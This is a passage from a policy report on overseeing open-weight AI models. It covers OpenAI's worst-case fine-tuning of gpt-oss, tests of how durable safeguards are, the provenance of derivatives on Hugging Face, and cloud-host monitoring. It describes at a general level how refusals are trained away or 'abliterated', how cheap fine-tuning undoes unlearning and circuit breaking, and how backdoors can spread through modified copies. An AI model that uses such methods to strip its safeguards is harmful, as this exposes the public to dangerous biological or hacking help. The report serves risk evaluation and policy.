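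One of OpenAI's tests shows how an auditor who examines only the released version of a model can miss a dangerous ability. The test asks long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, and human experts score roughly 20% on it. The released gpt-oss scored about 0% because it refused to answer. After OpenAI trained the refusals away, the model scored higher than the experts.

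### What OpenAI tested

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) considers whether someone could fine-tune the model to reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in hacking, and whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. OpenAI's internal safety policy defines High capability in biology as giving novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, towards creating a known biological threat.

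OpenAI made a version of gpt-oss that almost never refused, and found it kept its general abilities. It then trained one version to be as good as possible at biology and another at hacking. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical skill, good infrastructure and a seven-figure computing budget, but who could not build such a model from scratch. This is a demanding assumption because the attacker could spend a large fraction of what the original training run cost. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million chip-hours, or about $4.2 million at the $2 an hour used for DeepSeek-V3.

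The comparison models were o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged below High, and three open-weight models: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking. In the main biology tests, the modified gpt-oss did well on questions of knowledge but worse at troubleshooting failed experiments.

| Biology test | Expert score | Modified gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions on biological threats | About 20% | Above the experts |
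| Multiple-choice questions on practical know-how | 63% for a strong individual expert; 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between the two |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | 42% for the median expert | Below the median |
| Finding errors in 52 unpublished procedures | 36.4% for a strong individual expert | Below, but significantly better than the other open-weight models |

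Wallace and colleagues found that the biology version scored one point higher than o3 on practical know-how and lower on their other three tests. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran further tests with OpenAI. On average, the modified versions did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than R1-0528 with web access.

Extra training did little to improve the model's hacking. The original model had never refused in the hacking tests, so removing refusals did not improve its results. On professional-level hacking puzzles, the version trained for hacking scored 3 percentage points below o3. None of the models completed any of five simulated network attacks unaided. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach too early.

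Repeated attempts could make up for some of this. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75% of the puzzles. An attacker searching public code for flaws could make that many, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live system would probably attract attention.

"Worst case" here means the worst that OpenAI managed to produce. The training sets were fairly small, the tools were simple, and the hacking examples included no previously unknown flaws in real software. Better methods might have made the model more capable. But OpenAI had some of the best training methods in the industry, and most attackers would do worse. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger's warning that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but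 not that it is safe. The gpt-oss results are good evidence that the model is not easy to misuse, but weaker evidence about what a patient, well-funded group could achieve later.

### What the outside reviewers could and couldn't check

OpenAI asked three outside parties to review its method: SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang, and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. They saw an early draft of the study and unpublished details of the training data, and had a one-hour session with OpenAI's researchers. They made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent. As a result, it added more training data on laboratory procedures, created a new test from procedures that weren't online, and replaced an outdated virology test.

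METR (2025) describes tight limits on its part of the review. OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days. METR signed a nondisclosure agreement, needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account, and removed a reference to an earlier draft at OpenAI's request. It did not evaluate whether OpenAI should release the weights.

The biggest gap was in how OpenAI defined High. METR asked for clear criteria, and OpenAI replied that it made a holistic judgement. When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry but did not reveal them. The reviewers could help improve the measurements, but they couldn't check whether OpenAI had set sensible thresholds or left them unchanged once the results came in.

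OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains why the company mostly asked outsiders to review its worst-case experiments instead of repeating them. Large experiments of this kind need infrastructure and expertise that few organisations outside the major laboratories have. The explanation is plausible, but the outside check still relied heavily on experiments that the developer had designed and run. OpenAI offers to pay its assessors, though some decline, and says payment never depends on the results.

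OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the modified versions did not reach High, and the company went ahead with the release. Özcan and colleagues note that OpenAI had delayed the release in July for more safety testing, so the tests may well have influenced the timing. They also object that OpenAI made the decision without external oversight and by its own internal standards, which is a fair description of the process. No outside reviewer could have stopped the release, and no law at the time required a reviewer to have that power.

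### Marginal risk as a rule for release

OpenAI's second question was about marginal risk, the danger a new model adds to what people can already do with existing models and other tools. Thinking Machines later asked the same question about Inkling. It is often the right question for a single release, because withholding a model that adds no danger deprives people of its benefits without protecting anyone. OpenAI gave marginal risk more weight for gpt-oss than for its earlier models because it would have few ways to intervene after release.

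The answer depends on which other models are available, and that can change quickly. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with R1-0528, and SecureBio found that a modified gpt-oss generally did better. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out partway through the testing. OpenAI concluded that both were competitive with its modified model on biology, so gpt-oss would not significantly advance the state of the art. Some of the reassurance therefore came from other companies' releases. According to Özcan and colleagues, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability within weeks of gpt-oss without presenting comparable evaluations. A careful developer may be comparing its model with a baseline set by less careful ones.

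Choosing the baseline is also difficult. Someone who wants dangerous help from a closed model has to get past its filters and may lose their account, so an open-weight model with the same score can add more danger. Scores also don't measure how convenient a model is to run. gpt-oss-120b fits on a single high-end chip, while R1-0528 has nearly six times as many parameters. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they treated test scores as the only factor in marginal risk, although ease of use or fine-tuning could matter too.

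The deeper problem, as with Inkling, is that the accepted risk can rise with every release. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best open-weight model scores 40 on a scale of dangerous ability, and that society would face serious trouble at 60. Developers agree to release a model only if it scores no more than 3 points above the best one available. If each uses the full allowance, then after *n* releases:

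best available score = 40 + 3*n*

The sixth release scores 58 and the seventh 61. Every developer has followed the rule, and each can truthfully say that its model added very little. A marginal-risk rule becomes less protective as more developers join in, because the score rises faster. One company releasing two models a year would take three and a half years to pass 60, whereas five such companies would take just over eight months.

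Making the allowance smaller would help only up to a point. Some of OpenAI's tests had margins of error several points wide, so a developer could honestly report a 3-point rise as no detectable change.

An absolute limit keeps small increases in risk from adding up indefinitely. If developers also agreed never to release a model that scored 60 or more, the seventh model would stay closed however small its step. Wallace and colleagues recommend considering absolute as well as marginal risk for this reason, and OpenAI had its own limit for gpt-oss in the High level. But one company's limit doesn't bind the others. Once one developer releases a model that scores 65, the others can argue that withholding a model that scores 63 achieves nothing. The limit has to apply to all developers, or at least to those capable of reaching it.

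The baseline has risen a long way since these tests. A baseline that included Kimi K3, which successfully attacked a simulated company network, would probably permit far more than the one OpenAI used.

### How long safeguards can last

Developers could safely publish more capable models if safeguards survived modification, but so far most don't. Developers can train a model to refuse, or to suppress dangerous knowledge, which researchers call unlearning. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that such protections are consistently undone by at most a few hundred steps (adjustments of the weights) of further training.

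Their study tried keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. The researchers, from the nonprofit EleutherAI, UK AISI and the University of Oxford, filtered the training data in two stages:

1. A program searched every document for terms on a list drawn from papers relevant to biological threats. More than 90% of documents had fewer than two such terms and went straight through.
2. A small AI classifier read the remaining documents and removed those it judged dangerous.

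A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed everything the list had flagged, including many harmless documents. The team then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each and compared them with an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

The filtered models knew much less about the targeted biology, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. When the team fine-tuned the models for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology text, they resisted relearning the material for more than ten times as long as models with the older protections. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles didn't restore the knowledge either, though it quickly weakened circuit breaking, a leading alternative that disrupts a model's internal processing of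 dangerous material.

These results have several limits. A filtered model can still use dangerous information if somebody supplies it, for example through a search tool. Adding circuit breaking helped, but none of the defences withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied information. The models were small, and the tests were mostly factual questions about biology, not practical work. The researchers also had to exclude many questions because models could guess the answer from the options alone. Always choosing the longest option scored 46% on the original test.

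The attacks were also cheap. Each took about 17 hours on two chips, or roughly $70 at $2 per chip-hour, though these chips usually cost more to rent. OpenAI's imagined attacker could afford at least 500,000 chip-hours at that price. A larger model would cost more to attack, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Still, *Deep Ignorance* shows that filtering can defeat a cheap attack, but leaves open whether it would stop a determined attacker with much more money.

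OpenAI's experience with filtering was less encouraging. It removed some hazardous material from gpt-oss's training data with filters it had built for GPT-4o, and roughly halved the amount it used from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared the result with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without these cuts to its biology data. When neither model refused to answer, gpt-oss was no worse at biology than its general ability would predict. One likely explanation is that half of a large dataset is still enough to learn from.

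Casper and colleagues conclude that the details of filtering matter a lot, and complain that developers rarely disclose how much data they removed. Filtering seems to work best when it removes a whole scientific field, and less well for a narrow topic or for general behaviour such as refusing harmful requests. It may not help much against hacking, because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

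Newer work has found no general solution. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that unlearning tends to hide knowledge instead of deleting it, and that further training on as few as ten unrelated examples has broken some of the best methods. Another approach confines selected abilities to separate parts of the model, which the developer can withhold at release, but researchers have shown this only at small scale. The review also cites evidence that safeguards make a bigger difference to the dangerous abilities of larger models. If this continues, tests of the released version will become more misleading as models grow.

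Safeguards can make misuse harder, and filtering can probably do this more than the others. But Casper and colleagues argue that enough further training can undo any of them. A developer should therefore measure how much effort that takes and, when deciding whether to release the model, assume that somebody will do it.

### What the 2026 proposals would require

Casper and colleagues set out a research agenda of 16 unsolved technical problems, covering training data, durable safeguards, tests of modified models, gradual release and the tracking of copies. They consider tests of modified models necessary for judging real-world risk.

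The framework by Tse and colleagues is closer to a procedure for developers. It also has an unexpected co-author. Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, developed it with Z.ai, the company that had published GLM-5.2 without saying whether it had tested the model for misuse. Taken together with Zhang's paper and METR's criticism, it suggests the following sequence:

1. *Before training*, the developer decides what data to leave out and estimates how dangerous the model would be without safeguards.
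2. *Before testing*, it writes down which attackers it has in mind and what results would stop the release. Zhang would describe an attacker by technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time.
3. *Before release*, it tests deliberately modified versions and gives auditors full access to the weights and the model's internal workings.
4. *It compares the results* with existing open and closed models, and also checks whether a series of small increases has added up to a large one.
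5. *It chooses a form of release.* The framework allows full release if even a maliciously modified version would pose an acceptable risk, restricted or staged release if the risk is tolerable only with further controls, and no release if the model crosses a red line.

A material change to the model, such as new training data or a new ability to use tools, would require repeating the affected tests. This would address the problem with Inkling-Small, which Thinking Machines trained for two more weeks after previewing it.

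The most useful addition is to write down the assumed attacker and the stopping point in advance. Otherwise, two laboratories can both report that a model is safe from misuse even if one assumed the attacker was a student with a laptop and the other assumed a state weapons programme. Zhang compares the practice to registering the plan of a medical trial, which makes it harder to redefine success afterwards. If OpenAI had published its thresholds before testing gpt-oss, METR could have checked OpenAI's conclusion as well as its method.

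The framework also says that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because more people can modify it and nobody can monitor them all. But it gives no figure for how much lower, and leaves the decision to a holistic judgement that includes how well society could withstand the harm, so developers under commercial pressure could reach very different answers.

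How much testing a model needs depends mainly on how it compares with the best closed models. Models that exceed them get the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, while models well below them need only simplified evaluation. This saves effort, but as with the EU's systemic-risk class, a model can drop into a lighter category without becoming less dangerous. The framework's advice to review cumulative risk would help only if a developer were willing to act on it.

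Z.ai appears to have changed its practice. Tse and colleagues report that vetted security partners tested its next model, GLM-5.3, in controlled settings before wider access began, and that Z.ai published the full weights only after completing safety evaluations. They give no test results, and the steps were voluntary. Still, the case shows that a Chinese open-weight developer can delay a release for testing even when no foreign regulator can require it.

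### Testing for small developers, and the cost

A small developer would struggle to repeat what OpenAI did. Besides paying for computing, OpenAI recruited 19 scientists to set the expert score for one of the biology tests and 12 for another, all with doctorates and laboratory experience. The modified versions are also dangerous, so whoever makes them has to keep them secure.

Figures from earlier cases give a rough idea of the computing cost for three depths of testing. They don't include staff.

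| Depth of test | Basis for the estimate | Computing cost per model |
|---|---|---|
| A quick attempt to undo safeguards | The attacks in *Deep Ignorance*, on a small model | About $70 |
| Substantial extra training in one field | What DeepSeek spent on turning V3 into R1 | About $300,000 |
| A well-funded attacker | The budget Wallace and colleagues assumed | $1 million or more |

The deepest test could cost more than the one or two million dollars a small company might spend on training the model. Requiring it for every release would protect large developers from competition and do little for safety, since most small models are far from dangerous. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) argues that regulators should prefer the less burdensome of two equally effective tests. Regulators often can't yet tell which test that is, so the paper asks researchers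 to report each evaluation's cost and intrusiveness as well as its effectiveness.

Giving every model a cheap first test, and a deeper one only if it does worryingly well, would keep the total cost manageable. Suppose 50 developers each release four models a year. Giving all 200 models a $1 million test would cost $200 million. If they all took a $10,000 test first and only one in ten went on to the $1 million test, the total would be $22 million. That is well below the $60 million a year that the Just Security article estimated for a robust government testing programme, although salaries would add a good deal. The main risk is that the cheap test misses a dangerous model, so it should at least cover a version of each model with refusals removed.

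Several kinds of organisation could do the work. Government institutes such as CAISI and UK AISI already have hacking tests and some access to classified expertise, and could test a model before release if its developer sent them the weights. Specialists such as SecureBio know their fields but may lack the infrastructure for large training runs. A major laboratory has the infrastructure, but a small company might reasonably hesitate to hand an unreleased model to a competitor.

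A shared public facility looks like the best arrangement for small developers. It could reuse expert scores and test questions across models, and small companies wouldn't need to hold dangerous test material or make harmful versions of their models themselves. Developers in countries that distrust each other would probably need separate facilities, which would have to agree on common tests for their results to be comparable.

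Many small developers only fine-tune models that others have published, and they could rely partly on the original developer's tests. If OpenAI couldn't make gpt-oss dangerous with a large budget and excellent methods, a company that spends a few thousand dollars training it to summarise contracts is very unlikely to do so by accident. One worst-case test can therefore cover many modified copies without anyone having to find them.

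METR notes that OpenAI's assumptions left out an organisation with more resources, such as a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model for legitimate research and then publishes the result. Training methods and tools also improve, so a test from August 2025 becomes a less reliable guide each year to what people can do with the same weights. The original developer should state how much modification its tests covered, and anyone who publishes a version modified well beyond that should test it again.

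### The few-developer assumption after gpt-oss

The assumption about number held here because OpenAI is one large company, but it would fail if every small developer had to pay for tests this thorough. The assumption about reach held in part, because OpenAI let reviewers in but decided what they could examine and publish. The assumption about control held until the weights became public on 5 August 2025. Özcan and colleagues report that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without its safeguards were in circulation by late 2025. The assumption about sameness also failed, but OpenAI had planned for that, and its tests covered every copy except those modified more effectively than its own test version.

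The remaining oversight took place almost entirely before release. It consisted of OpenAI's own experiments, an outside review that improved them, and an internal decision that no outsider could overrule. Other developers could then copy the method from the published study, but they were not required to use it.

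## Hugging Face and the oversight of modified copies

OpenAI tested gpt-oss on the assumption that people would modify it, and many people share such modified models on Hugging Face. Anyone with an account can upload a model there. Each model has a page with its files, a description called a model card, and tags for details such as the licence. Hugging Face's public listing, *Models*, showed 3,192,960 models on 28 October 2026. Nvidia agreed in September to buy the site for about $12.9 billion, according to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026).

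### Millions of models and a few thousand popular ones

Hugging Face (2026) reported in March that about half of its models had fewer than 200 downloads each. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, studied the site's download records from June 2020 to August 2025 and found that 2,875 models accounted for 49.6% of all downloads. They compiled that group by taking the 200 most downloaded models in each of 265 weeks. In its report, Hugging Face attributed the same 49.6% to just 200 models, apparently because it mistook the weekly number of models for the total.

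This concentration could help auditors. The 2,875 models amount to about 560 a year, and if a light check takes one person-month, as in the earlier workload illustration, 47 full-time auditors could cover them. Many are small models that only classify text or images, so the real workload would be lower. But auditing by popularity would miss obscure copies, and someone planning an attack needs to download only one.

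Modified copies of a model often get more downloads than the developer's own version. In the October listing, DeepSeek's upload of its V4.1-Flash model had 117,000 downloads, while a compressed version from a research group had 1.38 million. A version of Alibaba's image model Qwen-Image-2.1 with "Uncensored" in its name had 2.18 million. Automated systems inflate these counts, which makes the counts a poor measure of how many people use a model. Even so, an auditor who tested only DeepSeek's upload would have missed the compressed version, which had far more downloads.

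Nobody agrees on how many derivatives exist, even for one family of models.

| Source | What it counts | Qwen derivatives |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, March 2026 | Derivatives in the Qwen family | More than 113,000 |
| Hugging Face, March 2026 | Every model tagged Qwen | More than 200,000 |
| Hugging Face, summer 2026 | Derivatives on its site | 151,448 |
| Alibaba, 2026 | Derivatives in its "ecosystem" | More than 300,000 |

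The last two figures come from TNW's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model*, which notes that Hugging Face can't count private copies or models on other sites, such as Alibaba's own ModelScope. *The ATOM Report* (2026) uses a narrower definition that leaves out derivatives with five or fewer downloads and copies repackaged for personal computers. Lawmakers who wanted to require checks on "all derivatives" would have to choose between these definitions. The checks would also have to keep pace with new Qwen derivatives, which are growing by 180 to 210 a day according to Hugging Face's summer report, as quoted by Constellation Research.

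### Family trees of models

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps how models on Hugging Face descend from one another. It uses the tags of 1.86 million models and every available model card. Uploaders can use a tag to name the model they started from, and the study links each parent to its children through these tags. A child can be a fine-tuned or compressed version, a merger of several models, or an adapter (a small set of extra weights that changes how the parent behaves). The study then compares parents with their children.

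IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 derivatives over five generations. Only two of its 18 direct children, both fine-tuned versions, had descendants of their own, so the other 128 derivatives all came from those two. A fault introduced in either could have spread to much of the family, and an audit of IBM's original model would not have found it.

Laufer and colleagues compared licences across 320,065 parent–child links and found that the child model's licence differed from its parent's in 14.98% of them, or about 48,000. Most changes were from restrictive licences to permissive ones. Google's Gemma licence, for example, prohibits certain uses and requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the agreement. When the licence changed, it most often became Apache 2.0 or MIT, which contain no such terms.

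Some of these changes may be lawful, and the study didn't check each one. But someone who downloads a derivative labelled with an MIT licence has little reason to suspect that the original developer banned certain uses. Mökander and colleagues wanted audit findings to shape the licences that bind downstream developers, and this plan fails if the terms disappear after one or two generations of derivatives.

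A derivative's model card was also shorter, on average about half as long as its parent's. About 30% of derivatives had cards labeled as automatically generated. Laufer and colleagues trace this wording to fine-tuning software, which writes a basic card for the user. A third of all models on the site had no card.

Widely used derivatives may be better documented. *Learning From the Best* (2026) examined 66,909 models on the site and found that documentation length was among the best predictors of a model's downloads. However, the popular model cards it examined closely mostly offered code examples and links to papers, which help people run a model but don't show whether anyone tested it for misuse.

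### What an audit of the original leaves out

A modified copy can behave differently from the original even when nobody meant to change much. On the day Thinking Machines released Inkling, users could get a compressed version from Unsloth, a group that repackages other developers' models. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* (2026) describes this version as 86% smaller than the original, with about 74% of the original's accuracy on one measure. A test of the full model would be a poor guide to how often the compressed version makes mistakes. The smaller size also weakens the protection that came from Inkling being too large for most people to run.

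Other changes are deliberate. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards, and that modified image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. They also warn that when many people modify a model in turn, any of them could add a backdoor, and it becomes harder to establish who is responsible for any harm.

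An audit of the original model is still useful for some questions about modified copies. A compressed copy is unlikely to contain more knowledge than the original, and a worst-case test like OpenAI's also covers most modified copies. Findings about refusals, accuracy and bias carry over much less reliably. Under the EU's one-third test, almost nobody who modifies a model becomes its provider, so usually nobody is required to test the modified copy.

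### Tracing where a model came from

When auditors find a fault in a model, they need to know which other models might have inherited it. The parent tags are the easiest evidence to get, but uploaders may leave them blank, make a mistake or lie to avoid the terms of a licence. Researchers have developed several other ways to check a model's parentage.

If both models' weights are public, an auditor can compare them directly. Training starts from random numbers, so two models trained separately should be no more alike than chance would predict. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) estimates that level by rearranging one model's weights many times and measuring the similarity each time. The rearrangements would make no difference if the models were unrelated, so if the real pair is much more similar than the rearranged ones, the models share an origin. The method confirmed that Miqu-70B,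 a leaked model from the French company Mistral, was derived from Meta's Llama 2-70B. But someone who wants to hide a model's origin can defeat the basic test by reordering the model's internal units, which doesn't change its answers.

An auditor who can only send a model questions can compare behaviour instead. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, give the suspected child and parent the same random fragments of text and record the next token each one produces:

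similarity = fragments on which both models produce the same token ÷ fragments tested

Unrelated models often agree too, so no fixed score proves descent. The test also compares the suspected child with a set of unrelated models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the child agrees with the suspected parent on 620 of 1,000 fragments. If its best match among the unrelated models is 410, chance can't plausibly explain the gap. If the best match is 600, chance could easily produce the gap, and the test doesn't find a relationship.

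Nikolić and colleagues tried the method on more than 600 models from Hugging Face. When it reported that one model was derived from another, it was right 90% to 95% of the time, and it found 80% to 90% of the real derivatives. That is accurate enough to decide which models to examine first, but not to justify removing a model or suing its uploader without further evidence.

The largest models in the study had 4 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well the method works on models the size of Inkling. The method can miss a derivative after heavy fine-tuning, and it can wrongly link two models that learned from similar data. Nikolić and colleagues didn't test it against people who disguise a model's origin.

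A third method uses the order of a model's training data. Later examples leave a stronger trace than earlier ones, and a derivative inherits that pattern. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) tests whether a suspect model, or even text it has generated, matches the order of the original training run. A match is stronger evidence than similar answers, because a separately trained model shouldn't match that order. But the auditor needs the developer's training records, and disclosure is declining. Longpre and colleagues found that models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

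### What a random sample can find

Auditors can't test every derivative, but they can estimate how common a fault is by testing a random sample. If 1% of derivatives have the fault, each test has a 99% chance of picking a sound model. The chance of finding at least one faulty model in *n* tests is:

1 − 0.99^*n*

If an auditor tests 299 derivatives chosen at random and all of them pass, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the derivatives have a given fault. The number of tests needed barely depends on how many derivatives exist, so 299 would do for 10,000 models or for a million.

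A sample is much less useful for finding all the faulty models. Among the 151,448 Qwen derivatives that Hugging Face counted, a 1% fault rate would mean about 1,500 faulty models. The 299 tests would find three of them on average, and users could keep downloading the rest. If only one model in 1,000 were faulty, the auditor would need 2,995 tests for the same 95% chance of finding at least one.

The calculation assumes that the test always detects the fault. If it detects only 80% of faulty models, the auditor needs 373 tests instead of 299. The way to choose the sample also depends on what the auditor wants to measure. Choosing models at random shows what share of uploads are faulty, but most uploads have few users, so choosing models in proportion to their downloads gives a better idea of how many people a fault affects.

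Family trees make sampling more useful. If one of the three faulty models inherited its problem, the auditor can test its parent and then the parent's other descendants, and may find hundreds more with the same fault. This doesn't work for faults that uploaders introduced independently, for example through careless fine-tuning.

### What a hub can do

Hugging Face can act on copies that the original developer doesn't control, and it has several ways to do so:

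- *Rules and removal.* It can ban certain models and delete those that break the rules.
- *Gated downloads.* An uploader can make people identify themselves and accept conditions before they get the files. The Centre for Future Generations would go further for the riskiest models and admit only researchers with checked credentials, as UK Biobank does for medical data.
- *Labels.* The site could show whether a model's licence differs from its parent's, whether its uploader removed safeguards, and which version any safety test covered.
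- *Scanning.* Software can search uploaded files for malicious code and some kinds of backdoor, though it can't establish that a model is safe.
- *Reports of flaws.* Users can already post complaints on a model's page, as one did about Inkling's licence. The site could also forward a confirmed report to the uploader of every declared descendant.

Forwarding reports of flaws looks the most valuable of these, because hardly anyone else could do it. Alibaba may not know who made most of the 151,448 Qwen derivatives, but each has a page and an account on Hugging Face. Improving labels might also take fairly little work. Much of the sparse documentation comes from a few popular fine-tuning programs, so adding fields for safety tests and changed safeguards to their templates would affect many model cards at once.

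Hugging Face tolerates models without safeguards. Uploaders openly advertise models as "uncensored" or "abliterated", meaning that someone has removed the refusals. Three such models appeared near the top of the site's October trending list, so the ranking was helping people find them.

Hugging Face was not necessarily wrong to keep these models. Safety researchers and defenders sometimes need a model that won't refuse requests, as Hugging Face itself did during the July attack on its systems. But the site could keep the models available without promoting them, by leaving them out of its trending list, and it could label them clearly.

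### Inkling's mirror and the limits of removal

By 17 July 2026, two days after Inkling's release, a user unconnected with Thinking Machines had posted a complete copy on Hugging Face using the site's duplication tool. According to the copy's page, its weights match a particular version of the original. But the tool reduces the original's change history to a single entry, so readers must trust this claim or compare the files themselves.

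If Thinking Machines found a serious flaw in Inkling and deleted its own page, the mirror would stay up. The company couldn't easily demand the mirror's removal, since Inkling's licence allows redistribution. Hugging Face could delete both pages and automatically find other exact copies by comparing the files' digital fingerprints. Compressed and fine-tuned versions have different fingerprints, so finding them would require the less reliable methods of tracing lineage. Hugging Face couldn't delete copies on private computers or on file-sharing networks, where the Centre for Future Generations says released models also spread.

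Such copies can be widely used. In August 2024, the company Runway deleted its page for Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image generator from 2022, and other users re-uploaded it. In the study by Longpre and colleagues, two of these re-uploads together accounted for 3.5% of downloads of models posted over the following year, ahead of DeepSeek-R1 at 2.8%.

### Should hubs be responsible?

The case for giving hubs legal duties is that they are few, visible and well placed to act. A regulator can write to Hugging Face, but it may have no way to identify an anonymous uploader. Nvidia's purchase would also put the site under an owner that can afford a large safety team. But Nvidia profits when people run these models, and Huang co-wrote the July industry letter. In the announcement, Huang promises that the site will remain open to every model builder but makes no comparable promise about moderation.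 Legal duties would make the site's safety work depend less on its owner's preferences.

The main objection to strict rules is that they would drive users elsewhere. People can already get models from ModelScope or file-sharing networks, and a less careful site might keep no record of which model a copy was based on and ignore reports of flaws. Auditors would then know less about modified models than they do now. A hub liable for every model would also have good reason to delete any it had doubts about, including models that safety researchers need.

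How many people would leave Hugging Face probably depends on the rule. The site is convenient, and popular programs for running models download weights from it automatically, so most users would have little reason to leave over a warning or a label naming the model that a copy was modified from. Someone looking for help with an attack would leave as soon as the site removed the model they wanted, but removal would still make it harder for others to come across that model by accident.

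The duties of a model hub such as Hugging Face should therefore be modest. A hub could be required to record which model each upload was built from, pass on reports of flaws, label models whose safeguards have been removed, and respond quickly when a regulator or credible tester identifies a dangerous one. A duty to test all three million models on Hugging Face would be impossible to meet and would probably close the site to small uploaders. Some testing is realistic for the few thousand most popular models, and the hub could share the cost with the developers of the original models.

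### The few-developer assumption on Hugging Face

The assumption about number failed completely for derivatives, though a few thousand models accounted for about half of downloads. The assumption about reach held for Hugging Face as a company but failed for many of its uploaders. The assumption about control failed for the original developers, while Hugging Face had some control, but only over copies on its own site. The assumption about sameness failed more clearly than in any earlier case, since modified versions sometimes had many more downloads than the originals.

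The remaining oversight came from parent tags that uploaders supplied voluntarily, outside researchers who could test any public model, and whatever rules Hugging Face chose to enforce. Auditors could use these to estimate how common a fault was and trace some of the models that had inherited it, but they could not list every faulty copy or withdraw copies that people had already downloaded.

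## Cloud hosts and deployers as points of oversight

Hugging Face can't delete copies of a model that people have already downloaded, but those copies still have to run on computers, and the largest models need computers that few people own. Regulators could therefore supervise the cloud companies that rent out computing power and the businesses that deploy models, even when they can't reach the developer.

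### Which models people can run unseen

A computer that runs a model at a useful speed needs enough fast memory to hold the weights:

memory for weights = parameters × bytes per parameter

Z.ai's GLM-5.2 reportedly has 744 billion parameters, which take up about 744 GB at one byte each. Nvidia's H200 processor has 141 GB of memory, so storing the weights alone requires six processors. Nvidia's *GLM-5.2* (2026) gives a slightly higher count of 753 billion, which would also require six. Processing users' text takes more memory, and operators often use servers with eight processors. Compression saves memory by storing each parameter in fewer bits, with some loss of accuracy.

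| Model | Parameters | Bytes per parameter | Memory for weights | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, compressed | 2.8 trillion | 0.5 | 1,400 GB | Ten H200s |
| GLM-5.2 | 744 billion | 1 | 744 GB | Six H200s |
| GLM-5.2, compressed | 744 billion | 0.5 | 372 GB | Three H200s |
| Inkling 2 Mini, compressed | 26 billion | 0.5 | 13 GB | A gaming computer |
| A typical small model, compressed | 20 billion | 0.5 | 10 GB | A good personal computer |

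Six H200s would cost about $180,000 to buy, at roughly $30,000 each. Renting them would cost $12 an hour, at the earlier estimate of $2 per GPU. Most people who want GLM-5.2 at full strength will therefore rent, and the company they rent from will have a record of them. A well-funded criminal group could still buy the hardware. A user willing to wait longer for answers could also run the compressed version on a workstation with 512 GB of ordinary memory. Nvidia lists KTransformers, which runs large models partly on ordinary processors, among the software that supports GLM-5.2.

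A 20-billion-parameter model can run without a cloud host. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites Meta's Muse Glimmer as an open-weight model small enough for a personal device. UK AISI's estimated lag of four to seven months is for the leading open-weight models, most of which need servers, so it doesn't apply to models of this size.

The best available figure for personal hardware is an older one from August 2025, when Epoch AI estimated that models able to run on one high-end gaming processor matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. The estimate relied on general benchmarks, which may overstate the ability of small models, so the lag on long, difficult tasks is probably greater. If the estimate still roughly holds, a host can monitor how people use models of a given ability for about a year before they can run equally capable ones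 at home.

### What a host can see

The Cairo Review's *Silicon Borders* points out that publishing a model separates its development from its deployment. This has created a market of cloud companies that host open models. How much a host knows about its customers' activity depends on the service it sells.

| | The host runs the model | The customer runs it on rented chips | The customer owns the chips |
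|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's identity | Account and payment details | Account and payment details | Unknown to any host |
| Prompts and answers | Visible, unless the contract rules this out | Normally hidden | Hidden |
| Other evidence | Volume and timing of requests | Number of chips, hours of use, network traffic | None |
| Possible responses | Filter, limit or refuse requests; close the account | Close the account | None |

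A company that rents out chips usually promises not to look at what customers do with them. Some processors also support confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted so that even the host can't read it. A hospital might choose this to protect patients' records, but it would also hide an attacker's work. A host that can't see the data would struggle to tell a customer removing GLM-5.2's refusals from one training it to summarise contracts, since both jobs use a few chips for some hours.

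A duty to refuse dangerous uses suits hosts that run the model themselves. Regulators could require them to filter requests to highly capable models, which would restore some of the protection lost when a developer publishes its weights. GLM-5.2 never refused to build attacks step by step in CAISI's tests, so a filter would make a real difference for such requests. It would also block some legitimate security work unless the host had a way to approve defenders. The rule would have to cover all the main hosts, or customers would move to the one with the weakest filter.

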